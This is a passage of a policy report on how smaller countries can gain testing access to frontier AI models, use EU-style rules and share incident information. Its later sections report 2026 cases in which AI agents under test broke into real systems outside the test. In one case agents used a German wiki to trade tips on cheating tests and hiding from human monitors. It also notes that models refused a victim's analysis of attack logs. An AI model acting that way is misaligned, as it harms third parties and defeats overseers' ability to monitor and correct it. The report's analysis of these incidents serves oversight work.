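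The events of September showed that voluntary access depends on the consent of the host government as well as the developer. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, called any British strategy that relies on the AI Security Institute beyond the next two years "unserious". Cavanaugh and Camilleri are less pessimistic and want the institute to do more work that does not need early access, such as developing Inspect, its free testing software, which several other national institutes already use. Both sides can cite the October reversal, since Britain did not have enough influence to prevent the loss of its access but had enough to recover it.

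For a country with no agreement of its own, the cheapest option is to let an ally do the testing. The ally can share its findings and explain its methods, but it also chooses what to test. The Zero Energy test, for example, simulated a network of Windows computers on a company's own premises with no cloud services, a setup the AI Security Institute itself called unusual today. A government whose hospitals keep their records in the cloud would want a different test, and so would one worried about fraud in Kiswahili. A country that relies on an ally also gets no findings when the ally cannot test a model, as happened with Britain in September.

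Pooling their testing work would give smaller states more say over the questions tested and save money. The Zero Energy network took five months to design, build and secure, whereas a typical run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, according to Help Net Security. Several institutes could build such a network together and then each run the models themselves. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant in a joint project like this lead at least one part of the test, have direct access to the models under a written multi-year agreement, and keep the right to reuse the tests it helped build.

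A pool of institutes would still need permission to access the models. Chatham House suggests that countries negotiating as a bloc could appeal to companies' interest in customer trust and a stable digital system. That might persuade a developer, but it would not have helped in June, when the American order covered every foreign institute, whether alone or in a group. The Network is also an awkward place to organise such a bloc because the United States belongs to it.

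Legislation could give testing institutes a right to access models, so that they need not rely on developers' goodwill. The EU's AI Office already has legal powers to demand access to general-purpose models, while Britain would need a new law. Narayan said in the summer that he would consider regulation if it seemed likely to help, as Sandle reported for Reuters. RUSI sees a further advantage in the EU's approach because the AI Office's powers rest on published rules, whereas the American government uses a classified threshold to decide which models to preview. A legal right protects an institute if a developer refuses access, but much less if Washington issues an export order, because an American company would find it very hard to disobey its own government.

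### Testing models that nobody can withdraw

An institute can test an open-weight model without asking permission. It can download the model, study its internals, retrain it to remove the safeguards and repeat the whole test a year later. The American review of models before release applies only to closed models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026).

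Open-weight models are not as good as the best closed models, but they are getting closer. The UK's AI Security Institute found that two recent Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had about the same hacking ability as frontier closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was 6 to 10 months. Developers have since released newer models of both kinds, so the gap may have changed somewhat. It may also be different for other abilities, such as biology.

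Even a few months can matter a great deal. OpenAI began releasing GPT-5.6 in late June, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time in the Zero Energy test. By late September, the company had released GPT-6 Astra, which succeeded every time. An institute that worked only with open models could easily have missed that change as it happened.

Testing open-weight models cannot replace early access to closed ones. If open models remain 4 to 7 months behind, one as good at hacking as GPT-6 Astra should appear between January and April 2027. Institutes without privileged access could then test that ability thoroughly, but criminals could download the model on the same day. By then, Britain, which tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, will have had months to warn companies and repair its systems.

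An institute that relies on open models still depends on developers to keep publishing them. If a company keeps its next model closed, the institute's results will become steadily less relevant. The models in the British comparison are also Chinese, so a country that uses them to escape American control becomes dependent on Chinese developers. RUSI notes that Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and expects restrictions on American models to push more countries towards Chinese ones.

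## Can common rules in smaller markets change how a model is built?

A state that cannot examine a model before release can still set conditions for selling it, which the developer must meet or give up the market. Few middle powers have imposed such conditions. Schwab and colleagues searched the laws, guidance, strategies and bills of twenty jurisdictions and found 382 provisions on the risks of general-purpose AI models, the EU's legal term for models that can perform many distinct tasks. Only 85 (22%) are binding law.

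### The law in twenty jurisdictions

Five researchers did the search between 8 June and 30 July 2026. They used only official texts, not summaries or press reports, and asked outside experts to check the results for each country. An AI model proposed many of the classifications, and a researcher compared each one with the original text. The team looked at four areas, covering the stages from a model's development to the harm it causes: assessing large-scale risks, testing models or verifying claims about them, prohibiting dangerous uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. When a full search found nothing, they recorded that as a result.

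Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions in all four areas, so governments largely agree on what needs attention. Their provisions differ much more in legal force. Ten jurisdictions have no binding provisions, while the EU and Brazil together account for more than half of all binding provisions.

| Jurisdiction | Binding provisions | Whom they bind |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 26 | Model developers, among others |
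| Brazil | 18 | Courts, election campaigns and offenders under criminal law |
| United Kingdom | 12 | Mainly online services and offenders; no model developer |
| South Korea | 8 | AI businesses, including model developers |
| Japan | 0 | Nobody by law, though government suppliers must meet purchasing rules |
| Kenya | 0 | Nobody unless parliament passes a pending bill |

The gap is widest for testing. Of the 136 provisions on testing and verification, six are binding, and only two of those, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's Framework Act, require the company that built a model to test it. Schwab and colleagues are inconsistent about the Korean article. They write in their summary that no jurisdiction outside the EU has a binding requirement for developers to evaluate their models, perhaps because the Korean duty applies to "AI business operators" in general, including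 companies that only deploy models.

Ninety of the 136 provisions let companies and agencies do their own testing, and thirty allow or require an independent tester. Governments usually name a kind of test without saying what result would count as a pass. Only two provisions, one from the EU and one from the UK's AI Security Institute, include uplift studies with human volunteers.

Prohibitions have a similar weakness, because a government can enforce most of them only after someone has misused a model. Of the 127 prohibitions Schwab and colleagues counted, 90 ban a use of AI. Another 24 ban a capability, which a government can check for before release. None of the 127 sets a level of capability at which it takes effect.

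Even the EU and South Korea, the two jurisdictions that bind developers, disagree about which models are dangerous enough to need stricter rules. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, though the developer can try to rebut this. South Korea's decree, issued in January 2026, applies stricter rules only to models trained with at least 10^26 operations that are also state of the art and capable of severe harm. Mistral's Large 4, trained with roughly 2 × 10^25 operations, would probably face the stricter duties in the EU but not in South Korea.

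Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile have drafted more demanding laws than many richer countries have, but none has passed. The Kenyan bill would create an AI commissioner with enforcement powers and have a regulator accredit independent auditors. Brazil's bill has been before its legislature since 2023. Chile's government revised its bill to follow the EU's law closely, and universities, companies and civil society groups all opposed the revision at public hearings. The government that took office in March 2026 has not supported it either.

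The counts are a rough guide. The researchers made one record for each section of a law, so a long law scores higher than a short one that demands just as much. They also based their four areas partly on the EU's AI Act, which makes the EU look more complete. Legal form can also mislead, because guidance that isn't legally binding may be treated as if it were. A Japanese expert told them that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". A bank in the United Arab Emirates that ignored its central bank's non-binding guidance on AI would risk its licence.

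### What the EU requires of developers

The AI Act applies to any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Since 2 August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to meet transparency and copyright requirements. If a model poses systemic risk, its developer must also run adversarial tests, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Models that were already on the market have a two-year grace period, according to *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The duty to deal with risks covers a model's development as well as its sale, so on paper the EU can regulate how a model is built.

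The law leaves much of the detail to a voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code's chapter on safety and security as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. The chapter covers dangers including major accidents, biological weapons and loss of control, and signatories agree not to proceed with a model when they judge its risks unacceptable. They must also write a Safety and Security Model Report. *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) explains that this report must describe how the company evaluated the model, the conditions under which it was red-teamed, how the company assessed systemic risks and how it handles incidents.

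OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Code. Meta has not, and The Decoder notes that it must therefore work out its own way to comply with the Act. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) points out that the Act still binds companies that refuse to sign. Developers can use the Code to help show that they comply, but only a harmonised European standard would create a legal presumption that they do, and Schwab and colleagues found that none exists yet for general-purpose models.

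The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. According to the EU AI Act Newsletter, the Commission can request documents, evaluate a model itself, demand measures to reduce risk, restrict a model's sale and recall it. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with annual sales of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion.

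The EU weakened other parts of the law that same summer. The Washington Examiner's *Europe wrote the AI rulebook Washington is arguing about* describes a regulation that took effect on 27 July and postponed the duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to sort job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027. Companies that build AI into regulated products have until August 2028. The rules for general-purpose models kept their original date.

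Their first serious test concerns the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, called a meeting of the EU's scientific advisers on 9 October, and on their advice the AI Office asked both companies about their security, external testing and monitoring. The replies arrived on 24 November. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) adds that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, whether any had affected European companies, and how the developers had changed their risk assessments since.

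Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings as early as December, but might not decide until January. The Commission has publicly confirmed only that it is studying the replies.

Both companies may argue that the law does not apply, because it exempts research before a model reaches the market. Punto Informatico quotes a Commission official as saying that the EU would not enforce the rules during testing, but that they would apply once a model got out and affected the European market, as happened with Hugging Face. Bloomberg's sources mention a broader theory, that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the Commission and eventually the courts accept that theory, European officials could demand changes to how a developer in California runs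 its tests, even when nothing has gone wrong in Europe.

The AI Office may struggle to use this power. Citing Schwab and colleagues, Iradukunda (2025) warned in *Leveraging the EU AI Code of Practice for Global South AI Safety* that the office has too few resources for its mandate and that the developers could end up leading the Code's implementation.

### A market large enough to matter

The EU's market is big enough to make a developer think hard before leaving it, but Kenya's or Chile's is not. Countries like these could try to get the same effect by adopting identical rules.

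An example with invented numbers shows how this would work. Suppose that a set of safety rules would cost a developer $40 million in tests, staff and documents. Three countries are worth $15 million, $20 million and $25 million to it in profit over the same period. If any one of them adopts the rules alone, the developer would lose money by complying, so it abandons that market. If all three adopt the same rules and accept the same evidence, it pays the $40 million once, earns $60 million and comes out $20 million ahead. In general, the developer stays if

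combined value of the markets > cost of complying.

The largest of the three countries can insist on the rules it wants, because without it the other two markets are worth only $35 million and the developer leaves both. The smallest country has less influence, since the developer still complies if it drops out and leaves two markets worth $45 million.

Providing documents and running routine tests probably costs a major developer little compared with what it earns in Japan or Brazil, so those countries may need less help from their neighbours than the example suggests. A developer is more likely to leave over a rule that delays its main product or makes it worse, and such rules are also the most likely to affect how it builds a model.

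### One model for the world, or two?

A developer that stays in the three countries does not have to change anything elsewhere. It can sell a compliant version to them and keep its existing version for everyone else. It will use the compliant version worldwide only if

cost of keeping a separate version > saving from not complying elsewhere.

Whether common rules can change how a model is built depends on the duties they impose. The figures below are also invented, and continue the example in which the developer has $20 million left after paying the basic cost of compliance.

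| New duty | Extra cost of a separate version | Extra cost of complying everywhere | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give regulators a detailed report | $1 million | $5 million | Complies in the three countries only |
| Train the model to refuse more dangerous requests | $30 million | $10 million | Sells the safer model everywhere |
| Remove an ability that earns a lot elsewhere | $30 million | $200 million | Leaves the three countries |

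A developer can meet a reporting requirement in one region without changing its model or filing the same report elsewhere. Changes to training are much harder to confine to one region, because a second model needs its own training, testing and updates. But the developer will make a change worldwide only if it costs less than the $20 million the developer gains by staying in the smaller markets. Those markets can therefore secure inexpensive changes to a model, but would drive the developer out if they required more expensive ones.

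Some rules require more than documents but don't require developers to change how they train a model. A developer can easily run a filter on its servers for users in some countries and not others, so rules that a filter can satisfy will probably have only local effects. A mandatory test is more likely to have effects elsewhere. If it shows that a model can help someone make a pathogen, for example, the developer may fix the problem for everyone, even if the only officials who see the results are European. If a rule arrives after training has finished, the developer will usually add a filter or write a report instead of changing the model.

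### Have AI rules spread as privacy rules did?

Supporters of the AI Act hoped it would repeat the success of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Companies around the world adopted much of the GDPR even where it didn't bind them, a pattern the legal scholar Anu Bradford named the Brussels effect. Greenleaf argues in *EU AI Act* that people use the phrase too loosely. A European law can bind foreign companies directly, other legislatures can copy it, or companies can apply it abroad voluntarily. A law may succeed in one of these ways and fail in the others.

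The dispute over AI is mostly about companies' own behaviour. Christoph argued in *The Window Is Closing for the EU AI Act to Have a Brussels Effect* (April 2026) that the comparison with privacy is misleading. To obey the GDPR, companies rebuilt the systems that collect and store personal data, and keeping a weaker system for other countries would then have been an extra expense. But an AI developer can sell the same model everywhere and vary only the documents, giving European customers full risk assessments and others the legal minimum. This costs little because the developer has already paid for the expensive part.

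Iradukunda had argued the opposite the previous October, saying that companies that sign the Code of Practice would follow it everywhere. The Code's safety measures apply to the model itself and not to each product built on it, and customising a model for every market is expensive.

Schwab and colleagues report that Christoph makes a concession that brings the two positions closer. Christoph accepts that rules for frontier models may eventually require changes to the models, and that the EU could then influence practice worldwide if it specifies those changes early enough. The two still disagree about how much the Code already demands. Christoph's description fits if a signatory can comply by writing up tests it would have run anyway, while Iradukunda's fits if the tests lead it to retrain a model or hold one back. Outsiders can rarely tell which has happened, because they don't know what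 the developer would have done without the Code.

The visible evidence favours Christoph so far. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that developers still use the GDPR's vocabulary in their privacy policies. Only Mistral, a European company, explicitly mentioned the AI Act, and only in a supplementary document. This is weak evidence about model safety, because a company could change its training without mentioning it in a privacy policy. The paper also came out only months after the duties had begun.

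*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) predicted that European rules for high-risk systems were particularly likely to spread through companies, mainly large American technology firms. The EU has since postponed those rules until the end of 2027, so nobody can test the prediction yet.

Few legislatures have copied the EU's AI Act. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* singles out Peru, though analysts there doubt that the country can enforce its rules. Otherwise, it found only Canada and Brazil drafting something similar. A Canadian expert has since told Schwab and colleagues not to expect a general AI law, because the government's priority is commercialisation. Many governments have adopted the EU's category of high-risk uses, but none of the other jurisdictions has adopted by name its category of general-purpose models, which matters more for frontier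 models. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, concludes that the Act's influence abroad looks more like experimentalist governance, in which governments try different ways of reaching broadly similar goals and learn from each other's results.

More countries may copy EU rules. *EU Digital Regulation and Guatemala* (2025) describes how this could happen in a small country. Guatemalan companies that sell to Europe would have to meet EU rules, and would then press their own government to impose the same rules on their local competitors. This works for companies that Guatemala can regulate, but an American developer has no local rivals there, so it would not have the same reason to lobby for the rules.

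A copied law can also be a poor fit for the country that adopts it. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) collects objections that poorer countries differ in their social norms, economies and capacity to enforce the law. A Kenyan regulator with a handful of specialists could not use the EU's power to evaluate a frontier model, even if the Kenyan parliament copied it word for word. *The Brussels Side-Effect* (Almada and Radu, 2024) warns that if the Act does spread, its side effects could undermine values the EU wants to promote.

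### Standards, shared tests and government purchasing

Countries that cannot agree on a law can still make it cheaper for developers to meet each country's existing requirements. One way is to write a common technical standard, which spells out how to carry out a duty that a law states only in general terms. Companies can already seek certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, or follow a voluntary risk framework from the American standards body NIST. Neither satisfies EU law. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) explains that a company can reuse the same work and evidence, but only harmonised standards under the AI Act will give a presumption of conformity. By June 2026 the EU had not formally listed any, according to World Commerce Review's *Europe's regulatory double bind*.

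Developers are not waiting for a common report format. Each has to decide whether to prepare documents for Europe alone or documents that regulators elsewhere can also understand and accept, as Christoph pointed out in February. Schwab and colleagues also relay Christoph's warning that companies will build temporary systems around their own reading of the rules, and that these will become expensive to unify later. Middle powers therefore have a reason to agree on a report format soon, even if they cannot yet agree on what the report must show.

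Mutual recognition goes further, because each country accepts a test carried out in another as if it had done the test itself. The market example depended on this, since the developer paid its $40 million only once. Small national differences can cancel the advantage of common rules. If each of the three countries also required its own tests costing $7 million, the total would rise to $61 million, and the developer would leave a group of markets worth $60 million.

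Countries can safely recognise each other's tests only if the tests are equally strict. In the pilot joint test, the American team's reading score for the same model was 9.4 points higher than the British team's because the American team used better instructions. If the questions had been about hacking, a developer would have preferred the British version, since a model that looks less capable also looks less dangerous. Countries that recognise each other's tests without agreeing on the method would let developers choose the test that makes their model look safest. The common guidance the institutes issued in July reduces this problem for simple automated tests but does not cover agents.

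There are also few tests to recognise at present. A foreign test can replace a domestic one only where the law requires a test, which for developers means the EU and perhaps South Korea. Australia will join them if it passes the evaluation law it is preparing for early 2027. The EU and the African Union have said that they will align their approaches to AI, but ECDPM's *How Africa and Europe could create global AI governance rules* describes this as a commitment without a roadmap.

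Governments can act sooner through purchasing because a ministry needs no new law to set conditions for its own suppliers. Japan revised its purchasing guideline for generative AI in June 2026. Suppliers fill in check sheets about assessment and testing, and the system must pass verification before release and again after any major update to the model. In Australia, the state of New South Wales requires its agencies to assess whether a system can be shut down without resistance and whether it shows signs of deception. If Japan, Australia and a few other countries used the same check sheet, a developer could fill it in once and sell to all of them. The governments would not need to buy together, though a joint contract would let them withhold a larger sum.

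The analyst Anton Leicht doubts that middle powers can constrain frontier development through domestic regulation. He distinguishes between conditions that require suppliers to produce evidence and conditions that favour local companies. Schwab and colleagues found no examples of conditions that favour local companies. Evidence requirements are easier to share because every country can use the same test report, whereas each would want to favour its own companies.

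Purchasing conditions bind only companies that want to sell to the state. A developer can also offer governments a special version, as it might to comply with a law. A ministry that has built its services around one supplier's model cannot easily threaten to leave. Financial regulators have similar but broader influence, because they already supervise banks that buy AI. The UAE's central bank expects the banks it licenses to have outside experts review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year. A developer that wants these banks as customers has to provide the information needed for the reviews, although the central bank has no direct authority over the developer.

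### Defectors, withheld models and tariffs

Each member of a group of countries with common rules has a reason to leave. In the market example, the largest country could offer to drop the rules if the developer built a data centre there. The two remaining markets would together be worth $35 million, less than the cost of complying, so they would have to relax their rules or lose the model. The smallest country could leave with less disruption, because the other two would still be worth serving. If the developer then sold one safer model worldwide, the smallest country would benefit from it without imposing the rules itself.

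The EU limits this problem because its law applies directly in every member state, and members such as France and Germany cannot exempt a developer in return for investment. A member can still lobby to weaken the law for everyone. World Commerce Review reports that some people in national governments and in the Commission itself supported delaying the high-risk rules. Groups like ASEAN, whose texts on AI are voluntary, have neither directly binding law nor a bar on exemptions.

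A developer can put pressure on a whole group of countries by withholding a product. This may hurt the countries more than the company, because a hospital or a software firm can gain far more from a model than it pays for it. Once voters and businesses depend on a model, a government will find it hard to let the developer leave. If the developer does leave, some users may turn to open-weight models, and a country could then face much of the same risk with no company to hold responsible.

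It is unclear how often regulation is the real reason a company withholds a model. Companies have an interest in blaming regulation for delays they would have chosen anyway. The EU AI Act Newsletter (2026) was already discussing Europe's access to frontier models in April, but the EU's long wait for Mythos also had other causes, including Anthropic's fear of leaks and the American export order in June.

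US government pressure is harder to resist because Washington can impose tariffs on goods such as cars or wine, which can cost a country far more than its AI market is worth. The US mission to the EU lobbied against the Code of Practice in 2025, and Donald Trump threatened tariffs over European digital laws that he considered discriminatory, according to Verdict (2025). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked tariff relief to changes in those laws. In April 2026, State Department official Jacob Helberg blamed the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law, for "90 percent of issues" in cooperation on AI.

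It is difficult to say how much Washington contributed to the postponement of the high-risk rules. Reuters reported in November 2025 that the Commission had proposed the delay after objections from large technology companies. But the standards that companies needed to comply with the rules were not ready, which would have been a good reason to wait under any American president. World Commerce Review concludes that the missing standards were not the only cause, and the timing supports that.

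Smaller countries would face the same pressure with less protection. The EU negotiates trade as a bloc, so the United States cannot offer France a separate deal on tariffs. Three countries that share AI rules but negotiate trade separately would be much easier to divide, and the United States would only need to persuade the largest. A group that wants its rules to last would have to agree in advance how to respond if one member is threatened, and perhaps share the cost.

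The planned investigations will show how strictly the EU is willing to enforce its rules. Trump already accuses it of using its technology laws to target American companies, and a formal case against two of the best-known AI developers would give him a new example. The Commission has kept the rules for general-purpose models on schedule, but it has not yet fined a developer under them.

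## What can partners tell each other about incidents and dangerous capabilities?

Bloomberg reported that even the European Commission, which can legally demand information from developers, had to ask OpenAI and Anthropic whether the summer's break-ins had affected anyone in the EU. Most middle powers have no such right, so they rely on developers, host governments and better-connected partners to tell them about dangerous models and recent accidents.

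### Four kinds of information

| Information | Who usually has it first | Who else needs it | What harm disclosure can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test methods | The institute or company that designed the test | Other evaluators | Show attackers how to draw out a dangerous ability; let developers train models on the questions |
| Test results | The developer and any institute it let in | Governments and companies preparing for the model | Reveal commercial secrets; tell attackers which model to use |
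| Serious incidents | The developer or the victim, whichever notices first | Other victims, governments, and anyone running similar tests | Expose a weakness that nobody has repaired; make companies reluctant to report again |
| Software weaknesses found by AI | Whoever ran the model | The people who maintain the software, then all its users | Let attackers in before a repair exists |

Timing matters as well as content. An institute can still use a test method that arrives a year late, but a test result is most useful before a model's release, while hospitals and banks have time to prepare. Software weaknesses are the hardest to handle because the maintainers need every detail immediately, and nobody else should have any until the repair is ready. If a weakness becomes known too soon, as serious flaws in the web language PHP did in October, defenders have to try to protect their systems before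 attackers exploit it.

### Two views of what to share

*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes a way for the British and American institutes to decide what to share with the rest of the Network. An official would ask whether an item contains company secrets or other sensitive material, and whether a leak could help someone build a more capable system or misuse an existing one. If both answers are no, the institute would share the item by default. If the risk is clear, it would withhold the item from the Network, though it might still tell a trusted ally. It would decide anything in between case by case.

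Under this scheme, the institutes would freely share evaluation standards, testing software and definitions of an incident. They would think harder before sharing detailed test methods, forecasts of future abilities, and results from after a model's release. They would withhold pre-release results, access to the models, and detailed reports of cyberattacks on developers, which could show a thief where a company is weak.

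Thurnherr was writing about the interests of the two institutes. A country with no access of its own would rank the same items differently, probably putting early results and incident reports first. The scheme keeps both from the Network. The Network's published work since then, mostly joint tests of older models and guidance on methods, fits the scheme closely. Thurnherr also warned that the advice would need revising if either institute lost its privileged position. Britain's institute briefly lost that position in September 2026.

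The 2026 paper that Canada's institute wrote for the Network argues for "maximum transparency", according to UK AISI. Evaluators should explain what a test was for and how they ran it, and withhold only selected details, such as question sets on weapons and hacking or successful ways around a model's safeguards. Withholding these helps prevent misuse and contamination, which happens when a model trains on published test questions and then scores well without having the ability the test was meant to measure.

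The two papers recommend keeping much the same information secret, but they differ on whether to publish detailed methods. Canada would publish them unless there is a reason not to, while Thurnherr would decide case by case. Canada's advice is easiest to follow when an evaluator owns all the information it holds, but much of what an institute learns about a frontier model belongs to someone else.

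### Why a recipient may have to keep quiet

Suppose the British institute tests an unreleased model and finds that it can break into a common type of hospital network. Norway, which signed a statement on AI cooperation with Britain in November, would want to know, but the institute's confidentiality agreement with the developer may forbid it from sharing the finding before release. An institute that breaks such an agreement risks losing its access because, as Thurnherr points out, companies can withhold information when no law requires them to share it.

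The British government might also classify the finding. Only people with a security clearance could then read it, and Norway's specialists in AI testing may not have one. If Britain first heard of the danger from American intelligence, it would need American consent to pass the warning on, because intelligence services share material on the condition that the recipient not share it further without permission. Norway would need the same consent to warn Estonia.

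Partners can often share information safely by removing dangerous details. A hospital needs to know which systems to repair and how urgently, but it doesn't need the model's method of attack. Another institute that wants to repeat the test does need the method, so removing it doesn't help in that case.

Reporting laws also limit what partners can share. California's law, as published by Counsel Stack, lets officials send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but it does not list foreign governments. The public cannot obtain the reports through a records request. The EU's law is more useful to outsiders. Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) notes that Article 78(5) of the AI Act lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with countries that have signed confidentiality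 agreements. It recommends this as a way for the United States to learn from Europe. Japan, Canada or Kenya could use the same article. For a country with no AI developers of its own to question, a confidentiality agreement may be more useful than another declaration.

### How the news travelled in 2026

In several cases disclosed between July and September 2026, AI agents being tested acted on real systems outside the test. The dates show what each party knew and when.

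| Case | When the agents acted | When the operator found out | When those affected found out | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 9–13 July | After Hugging Face had contained the attack | Hugging Face detected the attack itself | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July |
| Anthropic, three cases | From April | By 24 July | 27 July, for the two victims it could reach | 30 July |
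| Anthropic, a fourth case | January | August | After the August discovery | September |
| UK AI Security Institute | 25–28 July | 28 July | GitHub heard before publication | By August |
| OpenAI and a German wiki | About two months, around spring | At least some weeks before September | Moderators were deleting pages in June | 4 September |

Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew who was responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that five days passed between Hugging Face's public notice and OpenAI's. Paganini (2026), summarising a Reuters investigation, writes that OpenAI noticed the break-in only after the FBI had been told about it. The American government therefore learned of an American developer's accident from the victim.

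Victims cannot always raise the alarm themselves. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the incidents. Even a victim that notices an attack may struggle to investigate it. When Hugging Face tried to analyse records of an attack on it with two of Anthropic's models, both refused because the records contained real attack commands. Tom's Hardware reports that the company used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, instead. An emergency team in a smaller state could face the same refusal, so it should have a model ready that it can run itself.

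The European Commission seems to have been better informed than most governments. According to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, a Commission official said that both developers had told it about the July incidents privately before they became public. Thailand seems to have relied on public news. On 21 July, its computer emergency team passed on a public statement that Hugging Face had issued five days earlier, in ThaiCERT's *Hugging Face, Major Open-Source AI Platform, Hacked by Automated AI Agent* (2026).

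The German case was the last to become public. OpenAI's agents made more than 15,000 edits to a little-used programming wiki, where they exchanged tips on cheating in tests and hiding from human monitors. OpenAI officials had known about this for weeks before Reuters revealed it in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Seetharaman and Satter). The Commission then confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI but would not say when (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). After the Hugging Face attack, two members of the US Congress had written to OpenAI to ask whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them, Pat Ryan, said it had refused to answer. OpenAI may have reported to the Commission because European law required it to, whereas the members of Congress had only sent a letter. But it could have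 sent that report after the story broke.

Public databases are a poor substitute for a first-hand report. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that collects news of AI incidents and summarises it automatically. The monitor lists the wiki case as two separate incidents, both in the wrong year. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) gives the starting date as May 2023, and OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) gives it as spring 2024.

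### What a shared channel would have changed

No reporting channel could have protected Hugging Face during the attack, because OpenAI did not know about it. A channel that reached every frontier developer might have shortened the five days that followed, if Hugging Face had sent its alert with a request that each company check its own agents.

Events after OpenAI's disclosure make the stronger case for sharing. Anthropic began reviewing its own tests two days later, searched 141,006 test runs, and within a day had found three break-ins that it had not been looking for before, the earliest from April. OpenAI had detected irregular activity among its agents as early as May, according to Mission Local (2026). If OpenAI had told other developers then, Anthropic might have found its first case two months sooner and prevented a later one.

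The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) might also have benefited from a warning. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), 19 unsanctioned actions occurred in 10 of its 122 test runs between 25 and 28 July, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 was behind 17 of them. Anthropic had just stopped its own hacking tests and found that Mythos 5 was involved in one of the break-ins. The institute's account mentions no private warning from Anthropic. On 24 July, Anthropic could have sent a two-line notice saying that the model had attacked real systems when a test left it connected to the internet. This would have given away no dangerous detail and could have led the institute to cut the internet connection in its own tests.

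A warning might also have changed nothing. OpenAI's public statement of 21 July contained much the same lesson, and the institute still left internet access on. It later admitted that it had not revisited that decision quickly enough as models improved. A warning helps only if someone who receives it is responsible for deciding what to stop.

Reports also depend on how thoroughly operators search for incidents. Anthropic's first search missed the January case, and the company found it only while assembling records for METR, an independent evaluator (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI restricted its outside reviewers more. They could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, and agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked or how effectively it had investigated. A shared channel limited to what developers chose to investigate would have the same gaps.

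### What developers have to report

Tests before release cannot catch every problem, partly because people use general-purpose models in so many settings, as *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) argues. Several governments have therefore begun to require incident reports, but none of the American reporting laws clearly covered the events of the summer.

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that New York has adopted the same definition, and so has Illinois. Three of the definition's four categories apply only after harm has occurred. The other covers a model that deceives its developer to get round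 controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Arnold and Llerena doubted that the Hugging Face attack met all of these conditions, particularly the last. They also thought the order was backwards, because the duty to report depends on whether a model deceived anyone, and officials often need a report to find that out. A Californian official told state legislators on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". OpenAI fought an earlier, stricter Californian bill but now wants SB 53 strengthened, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

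The EU's AI Act requires developers to report incidents "without undue delay" but sets no fixed deadline. The voluntary Code of Practice sets deadlines of 15 days for serious incidents and two days for the most severe. These deadlines cover security breaches and serious harm, and The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that a wiki full of agents fits neither category well.

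Reporting duties are even weaker elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues checked whether each reporting rule states who receives the report, what triggers it, how soon it is due, and what happens to someone who fails to send it. Of the 27 rules or recommendations they found in twenty jurisdictions, only three state both a deadline and a consequence. Two of those are European, and the third applies to Brazilian courts that use generative AI. Ten jurisdictions have no reporting duty of their own. Outside the EU, no model developer in the sample has a binding duty to report a serious incident.

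### Near misses and small events

Most of these rules apply only after harm occurs, so they miss what could be learned from near misses. The malicious code that an agent offered to an open-source project during the British institute's test did no known damage, because a volunteer maintainer refused it. No jurisdiction that Schwab and colleagues studied legally requires such a near miss to be reported. The EU's Code defines near misses but lets the developer judge whether one is important enough to change its safety documents. South Korea's financial regulator has stricter guidance, which asks firms to report as soon as they think a serious AI incident may occur, but it is voluntary and applies only to finance.

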